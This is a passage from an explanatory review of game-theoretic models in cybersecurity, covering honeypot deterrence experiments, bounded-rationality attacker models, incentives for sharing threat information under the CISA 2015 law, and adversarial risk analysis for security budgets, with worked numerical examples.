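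The trained models beat every model without this training, including proprietary ones. No untrained model did as well as choosing among the placements with equal probability. Sayed and colleagues found that untrained models didn't consider whether the departing machine lay on an attack route, while trained ones learned to. The main remaining problem was that the models often output invalid sets of probabilities. The researchers chose the payoffs in these games, so the results measure how well a model imitates the solver.

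### What people do instead

All of this assumes an attacker who calculates correctly. Several experiments have put people in the attacker's place, and the best known is the Tularosa study by Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. More than 130 professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems, attacked a test network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the testers that deception might be present. Decoys combined with a warning affected the testers' progress most, compared with the group that had neither.

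This fits the deterrence calculation, in which a honeypot protects other machines only if the attacker believes honeypots exist. It gives defenders a reason to announce that they use honeypots, although security teams often prefer to keep quiet. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a defender made this announcement for years without installing any. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, attackers would come to ignore it.

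Edward Cranford, Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues tested a signalling strategy in a game where each participant plays an insider attacking computers. The participant chooses a computer and sees the possible reward, the penalty and the chance that someone is monitoring it. The program then sometimes warns that the computer is monitored, and some of the warnings are false. It mixes true and false warnings so that attacking after a warning gains nothing on average, as in the partial bluff with honeypot signs above. A rational attacker would therefore withdraw. Participants attacked less often than in a version without warnings, but more often than the theory predicted.

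The payoffs in the honeypot game may be the reason. When a sign is false three times in four, an attack gains 10 three times in four and otherwise loses 30. Someone who attacks three times has a 42 per cent chance of winning every time and concluding that the signs mean nothing. Cranford and colleagues reproduced their participants' choices with a model in which people judge an option by recalling how similar ones turned out. The model also showed confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite evidence against it, although the researchers had not built that in.

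Network size affects people's decisions as well. In *Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game*, three groups of 20 volunteers played against networks of 2, 6 and 12 web servers, half of which were honeypots. Players could probe some servers before deciding whether to attack one. With two servers, they chose not to attack in about half the rounds and attacked the honeypot in a fifth. With 6 or 12, they almost always attacked and hit a honeypot about half the time, no better than picking at random, even after probing.

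The share of fakes was the same in all three groups, so a model that uses only that share can't explain the difference. But the larger networks also allowed more probes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of network size from the effect of extra probes. The players didn't know whether deception was present in a given round, and the researchers expect that players who knew would have attacked more of the real servers.

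### Attackers who make mistakes

Collins and colleagues ask researchers to state how much rationality their models assume on each side, and which tasks a program will do for the defender. The Nash equilibrium and related solution concepts assume that every player is able and willing to choose the best action. Models of bounded rationality relax this assumption.

The most common is the quantal response model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. In its standard form, the odds of attacking rather than staying away are e^(λ*u*), where *u* is the average gain from attacking and λ measures how sensitive the person is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the person attacks half the time, and as λ grows the choice approaches perfect rationality. The table applies the model to the honeypot example without the test, with λ set at 0.25 for illustration.

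| Share of honeypots | Average gain from attacking | Rational attacker | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | Attacks | Attacks 73% of the time |
| 25% | 0 | Indifferent | Attacks 50% of the time |
| 35% | −4 | Stays away | Attacks 27% of the time |
| 47% | −8.8 | Stays away | Attacks 10% of the time |

Attacks now become gradually less likely as the share of honeypots rises, with no sudden drop at 25 per cent. A defender who stops at that share still faces attacks half the time, and cutting them to one time in ten takes almost twice the share of honeypots. Even a defender with too few honeypots for full deterrence gets some benefit from them. Researchers can estimate the model's λ from experiments, but its value may differ between penetration testers and criminals.

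Errors in updating beliefs matter too. In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, Yang and Zhu (2025) study an attacker who doesn't know which deception technique is active and learns by watching how the network responds. They call this attacker unaware, but it assigns a probability to every technique, unlike a player in the games with unawareness described earlier. The attacker updates by Bayes' rule while planning, but under time pressure it may show confirmation bias or base rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something was to begin with.

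The two biases can have opposite effects on a defender. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking that a server has a 10 per cent chance of being a honeypot, then notices oddities that are each twice as likely on a honeypot as on a real machine. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to 18 per cent after one oddity and 31 per cent after two. With the payoffs above, the attacker gives up at 25 per cent, and so leaves after two oddities. An attacker with confirmation bias who gives each oddity only half its proper weight needs four. One who ignores the 10 per cent starting point and treats the two possibilities as equally likely gives up after the first. Confirmation bias therefore helps a defender who wants to keep intruders busy in a honeypot, while ignoring the starting point helps one who wants them to leave, at least while honeypots are rare.

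Yang and Zhu focus on how long a deception lasts. They define a "window of superiority" as the time the defender keeps an advantage before the attacker works out what is going on. A second level of their model determines when the defender should switch to a different technique, given a limited number of switches. Using data from human attackers on a simulated network, they built a numerical case in which well-timed switches improved total rewards by at least 40 per cent. The defender's advantage still shrank the longer the attacker stayed. They recommend a larger budget, more sophisticated deception and better detection, so that intruders have less time to learn.

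### Measuring whether the deception worked

Counting alerts is a poor way to measure how well honeypots work, since a deterred attacker triggers none. In *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen (2026) propose comparing each game with decoys to the same game without them. The difference in the defender's equilibrium payoff is the "value of deception". The "price of transparency" is what the defender loses as the attacker gets better at seeing which machines are real.

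Both are easy to calculate for the 12 real machines. Suppose a successful attack causes the defender a loss of 10, the attacker attacks once unless deterred, and each honeypot costs 1.

| Situation | Honeypots | Defender's loss | Value of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honeypots | 0 | 10 | – |
| Attacker has no test | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Attacker has the test, defender adapts | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Attacker has the test, defender doesn't adapt | 4 | 12.7 | −2.7 |

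The test therefore leaves the defender 5 worse off, even if the defender knows about it. In the last row the attacker strikes an unflagged machine, which is real 87 per cent of the time, so the defender does worse with honeypots than without them unless catching an intruder has value in itself. If honeypots cost more than about 1.11 each, a defender facing the test should install none. Shahin and colleagues derive break-even conditions of this kind for decoys that differ in cost and quality. They also use a quantal response model to check how the results change when attackers are less rational.

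Their comparison makes it easier to relate results from different models, and it would reveal when a paper had reported a good payoff for a defence that added nothing. But their experiments are all computational, and the value of deception is only as accurate as the payoffs in the two games, including the attacker's.

Experiments on people can measure the difference without assuming any payoffs. *Guarding against malicious biased threats (GAMBiT) datasets* describes three, run on a simulated company network with several subnetworks, working services and user traffic. Participants started with access to one machine and orders to infiltrate the network, find valuable systems and take sensitive files, and the organisers changed the objectives every four hours. Some groups met triggers designed to provoke cognitive biases and others did not. Participants did not know which group they were in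 or which deceptions the network contained. They reported every hour on what they had tried and what they intended to do, so researchers can see whether a decoy changed an attacker's plan or only delayed it.

The effect on the defender's own staff is less clear. *Understanding decision making in security operations centres* says decoys could confuse analysts, or could let them make decisions with more confidence if false alarms are as rare as vendors promise. Its literature review names the Tularosa study as the only other significant research connecting cyber deception with how people make decisions.

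### What a honeypot reveals about its visitors

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a honeypot, so almost everything that happens on one is evidence about an attacker. The commands and exploits show what the attacker can do, and the files the attacker opens suggest what it wants. Honeypots are therefore one of the few sources of information about attackers' abilities and goals, which the other games take as given.

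Such evidence can change which of the two monitoring rates in the earlier example is better. The higher rate was better when the chance of facing a thief rather than a vandal was above 13 per cent. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent, and the defender puts a fake customer database on a honeypot. Thieves open it on 80 per cent of visits and vandals on 10 per cent. If a visitor opens the database, the chance of a thief rises to 47 per cent and the defender should switch to the higher rate. If the visitor ignores it, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

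Shinde (2020) built a program that gathers this evidence actively. It models the attacker's beliefs and uses decoys and false information to prolong the visit, which improves its estimate of the attacker's intent. In simulations and on a real honeypot, it recognised intent significantly better than common honeypot deception strategies. Longer visits carry more risk, because an intruder may use the honeypot to attack other machines. *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats the length of the visit as a decision that balances what the defender learns against that risk.

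Honeypots can also help a defender estimate how many attackers there are. The defender can leave a different fake password in each honeypot. If an address that never visited a honeypot later tries its password, whoever is using that address has information gathered from an address that did visit, though different attackers may control the two addresses.

Collins and colleagues think that the field has mostly wasted this opportunity. They note that some honeypot models let the defender learn about other players over time. But in moving target defence as a whole, which they take to include honeypots, they found no work on how a defender can tell how many attackers are present. They recommend modelling learning explicitly, over time and across many attackers at once. I think this is fair, and honeypots are the best place to start, because they let the defender see what the attacker does, as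 Bayesian games require.

Two problems would remain. Deterrence limits learning, because a defender who convinces everyone that honeypots are common will have few visitors to learn from. The visitors who do come are also not a representative sample of attackers. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who run the test described earlier and avoid any machine it flags, while the other half attack whatever they find. If the experts enter only 40 per cent of the honeypots they find, they make up 29 per cent of the visitors instead of 50. The defender can correct for this only by estimating how well the experts' test works, but experts who avoid a honeypot leave little evidence for that estimate.

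## Sharing threat information between organisations

A defender can also learn about attackers from other organisations. A bank that traces an intrusion to a set of network addresses can share those addresses with other banks, which can then block them. The decision to share can be modelled as a game between defenders, which avoids some of the uncertainty in the earlier cases. Collins and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that firms know which other firms they might share with and what those firms can do. The payoffs are still uncertain, because it is hard to say what a report is worth.

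The models also have a different user, usually a government or industry body that solves them to predict how firms would respond to a policy. The firms don't have to calculate an equilibrium themselves, but the body needs to know every firm's payoffs.

### Why neither firm shares

Sharing threat information takes staff time and may disclose customers' details or reveal a breach to competitors. Suppose each of two firms gains 3 from the other's information and loses 1 by sharing its own. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first.

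| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If organisation B shares, organisation A gets a payoff of 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −1 by sharing. A is better off by 1 if it withholds, whatever it believes about B, and the same is true for B. Neither shares, although both would be better off if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

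Firms that would withhold information in a single round may share it if the choice is repeated. Suppose the firms choose every month, and each shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. Let δ be the weight a firm gives next month's payoff compared with this month's. Sharing earns 2 every month, which is worth 2/(1 − δ). Withholding earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when δ is one third or more. In general, δ has to be at least the cost of sharing divided by the gain from the other firm's information. Never sharing is also an equilibrium for any δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

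### From two firms to a pool

The early models also let firms choose their security spending. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, assumed that each firm benefits from part of what the other spends. They found that firms that share information spend less on security but can end up better protected. Without a further incentive, however, each firm tries to benefit from the other's spending while withholding its own information, and both spend too little.

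In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) model firms that compete for customers who prefer better-protected products. Security in this model brings in revenue as well as preventing losses, and security spending and information sharing reinforce each other. They found that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries and to larger firms. To predict whether a sharing scheme will reduce security budgets, a regulator therefore needs to know how much customers care about security.

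Kjell Hausken (2007) added an attacker in *Information Sharing among Firms and Cyber Attacks*. In his model, firms share more when a breach at one does more harm to the other, and share nothing when they are independent. The table shows why, since A's net cost of sharing falls if helping B also protects A. Once that protection is worth more than 1, A shares even in a single round.

Later models have many firms and a trusted third party that collects reports, removes identifying details and sends the results to everyone. In one model that Collins and colleagues describe, each firm continuously adjusts how much it spends on finding vulnerabilities and how much it reports, and reporting more does more damage to its reputation. A third party can reduce that damage by keeping sources anonymous, but firms can still free ride, because a firm that stops reporting still receives everyone else's reports.

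The third party could instead send results only to firms that contribute. Suppose the pool is worth 3 to a member when every firm contributes, and proportionally less when fewer do. If a share *x* of firms contribute, a contributor gets 3*x* − 1 and an outsider gets 0. Joining is worthwhile when more than a third of firms contribute, but below that threshold members do better by leaving, and the pool empties. Paying each contributor 0.5 would lower the threshold to one firm in six.

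In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-Threat Information Sharing*, Deepak Tosh and colleagues (2015) assume that firms move towards whichever choice has been earning more. They conclude that an exchange can attract firms by lowering its participation fee, then raise the fee once sharing is established. Other models treat sharing as a coalitional game, in which firms pay a fee to join a group that improves their security. A group is stable when every member prefers to stay. These models address free riding by assuming that a group can exclude non-members and tell whether its members are contributing.

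### Not knowing the partner

None of the twelve papers on sharing in the review uses a Bayesian game. Most of their models treat the firms' payoffs as common knowledge, but in practice a firm may not know whether its partner will share information in return.

This uncertainty matters only when the choice repeats, because withholding is always better in a single round. Suppose the partner follows the rule above with probability θ and otherwise never shares. Sharing in the first month is then worthwhile when θ is at least (1 − δ)/(2δ). A firm with a δ of 0.5 needs to be 50 per cent sure that its partner follows the rule. With a δ of 0.8 it needs to be only 12.5 per cent sure, because it loses 1 once with a bad partner but gains 2 every month with a good one.

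A firm also can't easily tell a partner who is withholding from one who found nothing. If each firm has nothing to report in one month out of four, the chance that both report every month for a year is about one in a thousand. Under the strict rule, sharing would almost certainly collapse even if neither firm withheld anything. Firms need a more forgiving rule, such as stopping only after several silent months, but this also lets a partner withhold some of the time. Collins and colleagues note that no model they reviewed treats the discovery of threats as a random process over time, so none can be used to work out how forgiving a firm should be.

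### Legal protection and falling participation

The United States has tried to reduce the legal risks of sharing threat information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act protects firms from lawsuits and antitrust liability when they share this information with each other or the government. The Act also exempts the shared information from disclosure laws and requires firms to remove personal details before sharing it.

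The government carries out the Act's sharing requirements through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary programme. Participants connect a server to their security equipment and exchange indicators, such as the address of a malicious website, machine to machine. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has run it since 2016. These details come from the department's inspector general, in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

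| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65 per cent from 2020 to 2024, while the Act was fully in force. Legal protection may have been necessary for sharing, but it wasn't enough to keep participants. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes an earlier audit that attributed the decline partly to the agency's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The number of indicators shared fell sharply in 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns that the audit didn't specify.

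Most of the recovery also came from one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89 per cent of that year's public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. A game in which every firm has the same payoffs can't easily produce that pattern. The platform passes on indicators that its own customers contribute, so sharing probably costs it very little. A model of AIS would need a few large contributors with low costs and many small members who mostly receive indicators, and it would have to show what happens when a large contributor leaves.

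Little is known about how much the recipients gain. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those they interviewed found the programme useful, but satisfied members may have been more likely to reply.

### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress restored it six weeks later, then let it lapse again for a few days around the end of January 2026, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. The February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry and ran to 30 September 2026, according to the legal briefing *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key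 cyber info-sharing law*.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill includes a ten-year renewal and the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

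Nobody seems to have measured whether the lapses changed how much organisations shared. The inspector general's figures stop at 2024, so the evidence comes from people in the field. About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the agency, said that sharing was "holding steady". The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) gives no figures from him. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to sharing.

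The repeated game can produce this pattern. If losing legal protection raises the cost of sharing from 1 to 2, two firms that trust each other completely can sustain sharing only if δ is at least 2/3, up from 1/3. The threshold is 1/2 if they expect the protection to return after one month. Established partners with a δ of 0.8 would keep sharing whether or not they expected it to return. But a newcomer with the same δ that expected the lapse to last would have to be 50 per cent sure of its partner, up from 12.5 per cent. The costs are invented, so this shows only that the two men's impressions are consistent with each other.

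Delay may have been a bigger problem than volume. At an October 2025 conference, Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that companies were slowly bringing lawyers back into sharing decisions. He recalled that before 2015 legal reviews often took so long that the information was out of date when it arrived, according to the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity.

Even with monthly AIS totals, the effect would be hard to isolate. The first lapse overlapped with a government shutdown, and senators had already proposed retroactive protection, so some firms may have expected to be protected throughout. Reports from one large contributor could also hide a decline among the others. A better test would leave out the largest contributor and compare how many of the others sent reports, and how quickly, before, during and after each lapse.

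### Information without units

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) shared almost ten times as many indicators in 2024 as in 2023, but the increase doesn't measure how much better informed its members were. A 2022 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found limited progress in improving the quality of the information, which was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

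Collins and colleagues' main criticism of game-theoretic models of information sharing is that they treat threat information as an abstract quantity without units, so nobody can compare an exchange in a model with a real one. In the differential games, firms share information continuously. The models leave out the work of formatting a report and removing sensitive details, and they include no mechanism by which receiving a report makes a firm safer.

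The review recommends building models on STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), the standard format for exchanging threat reports, which AIS already uses. A STIX report consists of separate, linked objects, such as an indicator, a piece of malware or an attack technique. A modeller could therefore replace "an amount of information" with, say, 40 malicious addresses and one description of a new technique, and estimate the staff time needed to prepare each.

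STIX also has optional fields for the sender's confidence and the date an indicator stops being valid. These would help a modeller represent that attackers can change addresses within hours but usually take longer to change their methods. But the format doesn't show how valuable a report is, which depends on what software the recipient runs and who is attacking it. Collins and colleagues suggest rating reports with a system inspired by CVSS. Like a CVSS score, a single public score would not reflect those differences between recipients.

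### A report of unknown value

A Bayesian model could represent this uncertainty by giving each partner a hidden type. Suppose a useful report is worth 12 to the firm that receives it and any other report is worth nothing. A good partner sends a useful report one month in four, and a poor partner one month in twenty. Their reports are worth 3 and 0.6 a month on average, and sharing still costs 1. A firm that thinks both types equally likely expects to receive reports worth 1.8 a month.

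After six months without a useful report, the chance that the partner is good falls from 50 to 19 per cent under Bayes' rule, and the expected gain falls to about 1.07. Ignoring the value of learning more, sharing is then worthwhile only for a firm with a δ of at least 0.94. After a seventh such month, the expected gain is below the cost and the firm should stop, though a very patient firm might continue a little longer to learn more about its partner.

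The firm will sometimes be wrong to stop sharing, because a good partner has a 13 per cent chance of sending nothing useful for seven months in a row. The partner has the same problem when judging the firm. Neither knows how useful its own reports have been to the other, so neither can tell how close the other is to leaving.

The firm may not recognise a useful report. If it blocks an address and the intruder never appears, it can't tell whether the report prevented an attack or no attack was coming. If the firm notices only half of the useful reports, the chance that a good partner seems useless for seven months rises from 13 to 39 per cent. The model therefore needs both the probability that a report is useful and the probability that the firm notices its benefit.

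## Choosing a security budget when the attacker's payoffs are guesses

A firm that can't tell whether a threat report helped will also struggle to tell what its security spending achieves. To choose between stronger protection and more insurance, it has to estimate how likely an attack is under each option, and that depends on what an attacker would gain. Most of the models described so far require a single number for that gain. Other methods let the defender enter a range, a set of probabilities or a collection of expert opinions.

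### A range instead of a number

In the monitoring game, suppose the defender knows only that a success is worth between 2 and 8 to the attacker, who still loses 1 from a failure. The monitoring rate needed to deter the attacker is then between 67 and 89 per cent. Engineers use the term uncertainty propagation for calculating how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its results. Here, a fourfold range in the attacker's gain produces a fairly narrow range of monitoring rates. A cautious defender can monitor at the top of that range, because monitoring more than necessary adds little to its loss in this game.

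An interval doesn't show which values are likely, so a defender who prepares for the worst bases the choice entirely on its upper end. In *Quantifying Mixed Uncertainties in Cyber Attacker Payoffs*, Samrat Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) use probabilities to represent differences between attackers, and upper and lower bounds to represent the defender's ignorance of those probabilities. Suppose a defender believes that between 10 and 30 per cent of attackers are thieves and the rest are vandals. The earlier threshold of 13 per cent falls inside that range, so the bounds alone don't show which monitoring rate is better. But the lower rate saves only 0.08 a round if the share of thieves is 10 per cent and loses 0.42 if it is 30, which favours the higher rate.

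### Simulating the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced in 2009, solves only the defender's problem. It treats an attack as an uncertain event, like a fire, but estimates its probability by working through the attacker's decision many times with different guesses about the attacker.

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) gives a small example. Defending an asset costs 100, and a successful attack costs the defender 200. An attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the asset is undefended and 20 per cent if it is defended. The attacker pays 100 to attack and gains 200 from a success, so an attack earns 60 on average if the asset is undefended and loses 60 if it is defended. The attacker therefore attacks only if the asset is undefended,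 and the defender loses 100 by defending and an average of 160 by not defending.

Now suppose the defender doesn't know the attacker's exact gain but knows it is below 500, so defending would deter an attack. Attacking the undefended asset is worthwhile only if the gain is above 125, so the defender only needs to estimate the probability of that, and should defend if it is more than 62.5 per cent.

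*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff and 90 computers. The paper simplifies the case and masks its data for confidentiality. The company's premises are worth €5 million, its computers €200,000 and its market share €1.5 million in next year's profits. It faces fires, computer viruses and one hostile competitor, who may flood its website with traffic to take it offline and win the company's customers.

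The company can buy a fire alarm system, a firewall, staff training and one of four sizes of flood protection, which makes 40 combinations. With four insurance options, it has 160 choices. The chance of a fire, about 2 per cent a year, comes from the fire brigade's records in the city of Vitoria. There are no such records for the competitor, so the researchers simulate its decision:

1. Draw a possible competitor at random, with its own attack strength, chance of detection, penalty if detected and appetite for risk.
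2. Work out that competitor's average payoff from every number of attacks between 0 and 30, given the company's protection.
3. Record the best number.
4. Repeat 1,000 times for each size of protection, and use the frequencies as probabilities of attack.
5. Simulate 1,000 years for each of the 160 choices, using those probabilities, and pick the choice with the best average score.

Protection is measured in gigabits per second (Gbps) of traffic absorbed. The third column below follows from the paper's assumption that attacks average 5 Gbps.

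| Flood protection | Price a year | Attacks that get through | Average number of attacks simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% | 28 |
| 2 Gbps | €2,400 | 95% | 28 |
| 5 Gbps | €3,600 | 44% | 27 |
| 10 Gbps | €4,800 | 3% | 21 |
| 1,000 Gbps | €12,000 | 0% | 0 |

The best choice combines the largest flood protection, the firewall, the fire alarm system and comprehensive insurance. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means a loss of €7 million, it scores 0.9954, which is equivalent to losing about €20,000 for certain. The worst choices have no flood protection and score about 0.824, equivalent to losing about €820,000 for certain.

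### Testing the company's answer

Rios Insua and colleagues recommend varying the inputs to see whether the best choice changes, because the leading choices score almost the same and many inputs are judgements. They don't report results from such a test, but their published figures are enough for a rough one.

The second-best choice scores 0.9950 and differs only in having traditional insurance, which doesn't cover virus removal. With the firewall, the company would expect five or six infections a year at €31 each, so the extra cover is worth about €130 and adds €100 to €200 to the premium. The two policies are almost equally good, yet the gap between their scores is worth about €1,800. Most of that gap must be simulation noise, since 1,000 simulated years contain only about 22 fires. The preference for having insurance at all is reliable, but only because, in the model, a policy costing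 a few hundred euros pays out about €19,000 a year on average.

The choice of flood protection is more sensitive because it depends on how much risk the competitor will accept. With 10 Gbps of protection, about 3 per cent of attacks get through. Each successful attack keeps the site offline for about four hours, at roughly €10,000 an hour in lost business, so an attempt gains the competitor about €1,200 on average. Launching it costs €792, and a 0.2 per cent chance of being caught, with an average penalty of €2.43 million, adds an average of €4,860. A competitor who cared only about average profit would therefore not attack.

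The simulated competitors all attack anyway, because the paper gives them a strong taste for gambling, so rare large gains count for far more than the risk of being caught. The largest protection adds €7,200 to the price. It avoids losses of about €25,000 against these competitors, but adds no benefit against a competitor who cares about average profit. The company should buy it if it thinks the chance of facing a gambler is above about 28 per cent.

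### Counting the guesses

In *Insider threat modeling*, Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) count the probability distributions that each approach needs when *n* players move at once. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender needs one for each of the other players, or *n* − 1 in total. A Bayesian game solves every player's problem together, so the modeller needs each player's beliefs about each of the others, or *n*(*n* − 1) distributions. With one defender and three attackers, the totals are 3 for adversarial risk analysis and 12 for the Bayesian game.

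This count slightly overstates the advantage of adversarial risk analysis over the Bayesian game. If the players share a common prior and their types are independent, everyone holds the same beliefs about any given player, and the Bayesian game needs only four distributions. The defender may also need several more distributions to build each of their three. To simulate an attacker, the defender has to guess the attacker's payoffs, how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is, and what the attacker expects the defender to do.

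The last guess is unnecessary when the attacker sees the defence before choosing, as in the company's case. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) shows that the method then gives the same answer as a Bayesian game, with the simulated attackers as the types and their frequencies as the prior. The earlier defender who weighed a vandal against a thief was in effect doing adversarial risk analysis with two simulated attackers. In such cases, the method adds a procedure for producing the types and their probabilities.

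### Where the guessing stops

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, among others, proposed in 1982 that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's actions and choose the best response. Harsanyi criticised the proposal the same year, and game theorists still have good reason to doubt it.

The probabilities may be no more reliable than the payoffs they replace. The company's simulated competitors are small variations on its own estimates, with attacks that last three to six hours on average instead of exactly four. None of them is an extortionist or cares only about average profit. The spread of their choices therefore understates the company's uncertainty, and a manager could easily mistake the 1,000 simulated attackers for evidence, though they all come from the company's own estimates.

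When both sides move at once, the defender also has to decide how many rounds of "I think that they think that I think" to follow. In the monitoring game, the best replies form a cycle, so the recommendation reverses with each extra round and depends on where the analyst chooses to stop.

Banks and colleagues reply that the defender should stop reasoning at the point where it has no further information, and treat the possibilities there as equally likely. They cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two steps ahead. The defender can also assign probabilities to different kinds of opponent. Suppose it thinks the attacker is equally likely to be playing the equilibrium, choosing at random, or responding to a defender who chooses at random. These three types attack 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the time respectively, an average of 57 per cent, so the defender should monitor.

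In a Nash equilibrium, the regress ends with the assumption that players know each other's judgements, so the game theorist has also chosen a stopping point. Banks and colleagues add that their solutions tend to be less sensitive to errors because they allow for a range of possible attacker judgements, while a Nash equilibrium uses a single estimate. They concede that none of their criticisms of game theory is decisive and that every version of their own method takes considerable effort.

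The reply is convincing when the defender commits first, because there is then no endless regress of each side guessing at the other's guesses. It is weaker when the two sides meet repeatedly and neither sees the other's plan, because adversarial risk analysis recommends the action with the best average result. This is usually a fixed action, which an attacker could learn to exploit.

Repeated play gives the defender evidence, if the model can use it. Wang and Neil say simulation can't absorb new observations in real time, so they replace it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. In their example, a defender who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the attacker's gain is above 125 leaves the asset undefended. That chance falls to 17 per cent if a period passes without a successful attack, but rises to 100 per cent if an attack succeeds, and the defender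 should then start defending.

### Payoffs that are whole distributions

Stefan Rass, Sandra König and Stefan Schauer instead model a defender who doesn't know how much damage an attack would do to their own systems and who consults experts who disagree. Averaging the experts' ratings would hide the disagreement, so the model uses every rating to represent each payoff as a probability distribution over levels of damage.

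*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022) gives an example with a network of three machines. The attacker exploits either a buffer overflow (a memory error) or a remote login service. The defender either patches software or switches services off. Six imagined experts rate the remaining risk, and some leave some ratings blank.

| Defence | Against buffer overflow | Against remote access |
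|---|---|---|
| Patch | 2 low, 3 medium, 1 high | 1 low, 1 medium, 3 high |
| Switch off services | 1 medium, 3 high | 2 low, 3 medium |

The model ranks two distributions by the chance of the worst level of damage, and the smaller chance is better. If these chances are equal, it compares the next level down. For losses on a continuous scale, it compares the curves near the largest possible loss. It ignores everything below the first difference, including the average. If low, medium and high damage mean losses of 1, 50 and 100, an action with a 1 per cent chance of high damage and otherwise low damage loses about 2 on average. The model ranks it below an action with a 0.9 per cent chance of high damage and otherwise medium damage, which loses about 50 on average. This suits a hospital that wants to avoid a catastrophe whatever else it loses, but not a firm with a budget to balance.

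The game is zero-sum, so the defender needs no estimate of the attacker's payoffs. The defender's strategy limits the chance of the worst damage whatever the attacker wants, as long as the attacker uses only the listed attacks. Rass and colleagues turn each rating into a small bell curve, add the curves and solve the game by fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the other's past moves. After 1,000 rounds, the defender patches 87.5 per cent of the time and switches off services on about one day in eight.

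The raw ratings support a different mix. If the counts are treated as probabilities, a defender who patches 63 per cent of the time faces a 38 per cent chance of high damage from either attack. With the published mix, the chance is 24 per cent for a buffer overflow but 52.5 per cent for remote access, so the attacker would choose remote access. The smoothing causes the difference, because the program compares the heights of the curves at "high", and a curve is taller where the experts agree more closely. Three "high" ratings out of four give a curve about four and a half times as tall as three out of five, although the probabilities are 75 and 60 per cent.

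Rass and colleagues also argue that the smoothing allows for zero-days, because the curves extend beyond the highest damage any expert named. But a bell curve centred on "high" has half its area above that point, so about half of every "high" rating counts as zero-day risk. That number reflects how pessimistic the experts are about known attacks and contains no information about unknown ones.

### The corrected equilibrium

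The researchers have amended their claims about the mathematics. Their first papers, from 2015 onwards, stated that the ranking could compare any two distributions of bounded losses of the kind they used, and that the games could be solved for Nash equilibria much like ordinary games. Bürgin (2021) found errors in both claims in *Distribution-Valued Games*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Passau. Some pairs of distributions can't be ranked because each keeps overtaking the other as the losses approach the maximum. When the damage falls into a finite number of levels, almost all such games have a Nash equilibrium only if they have one in which nobody randomises.

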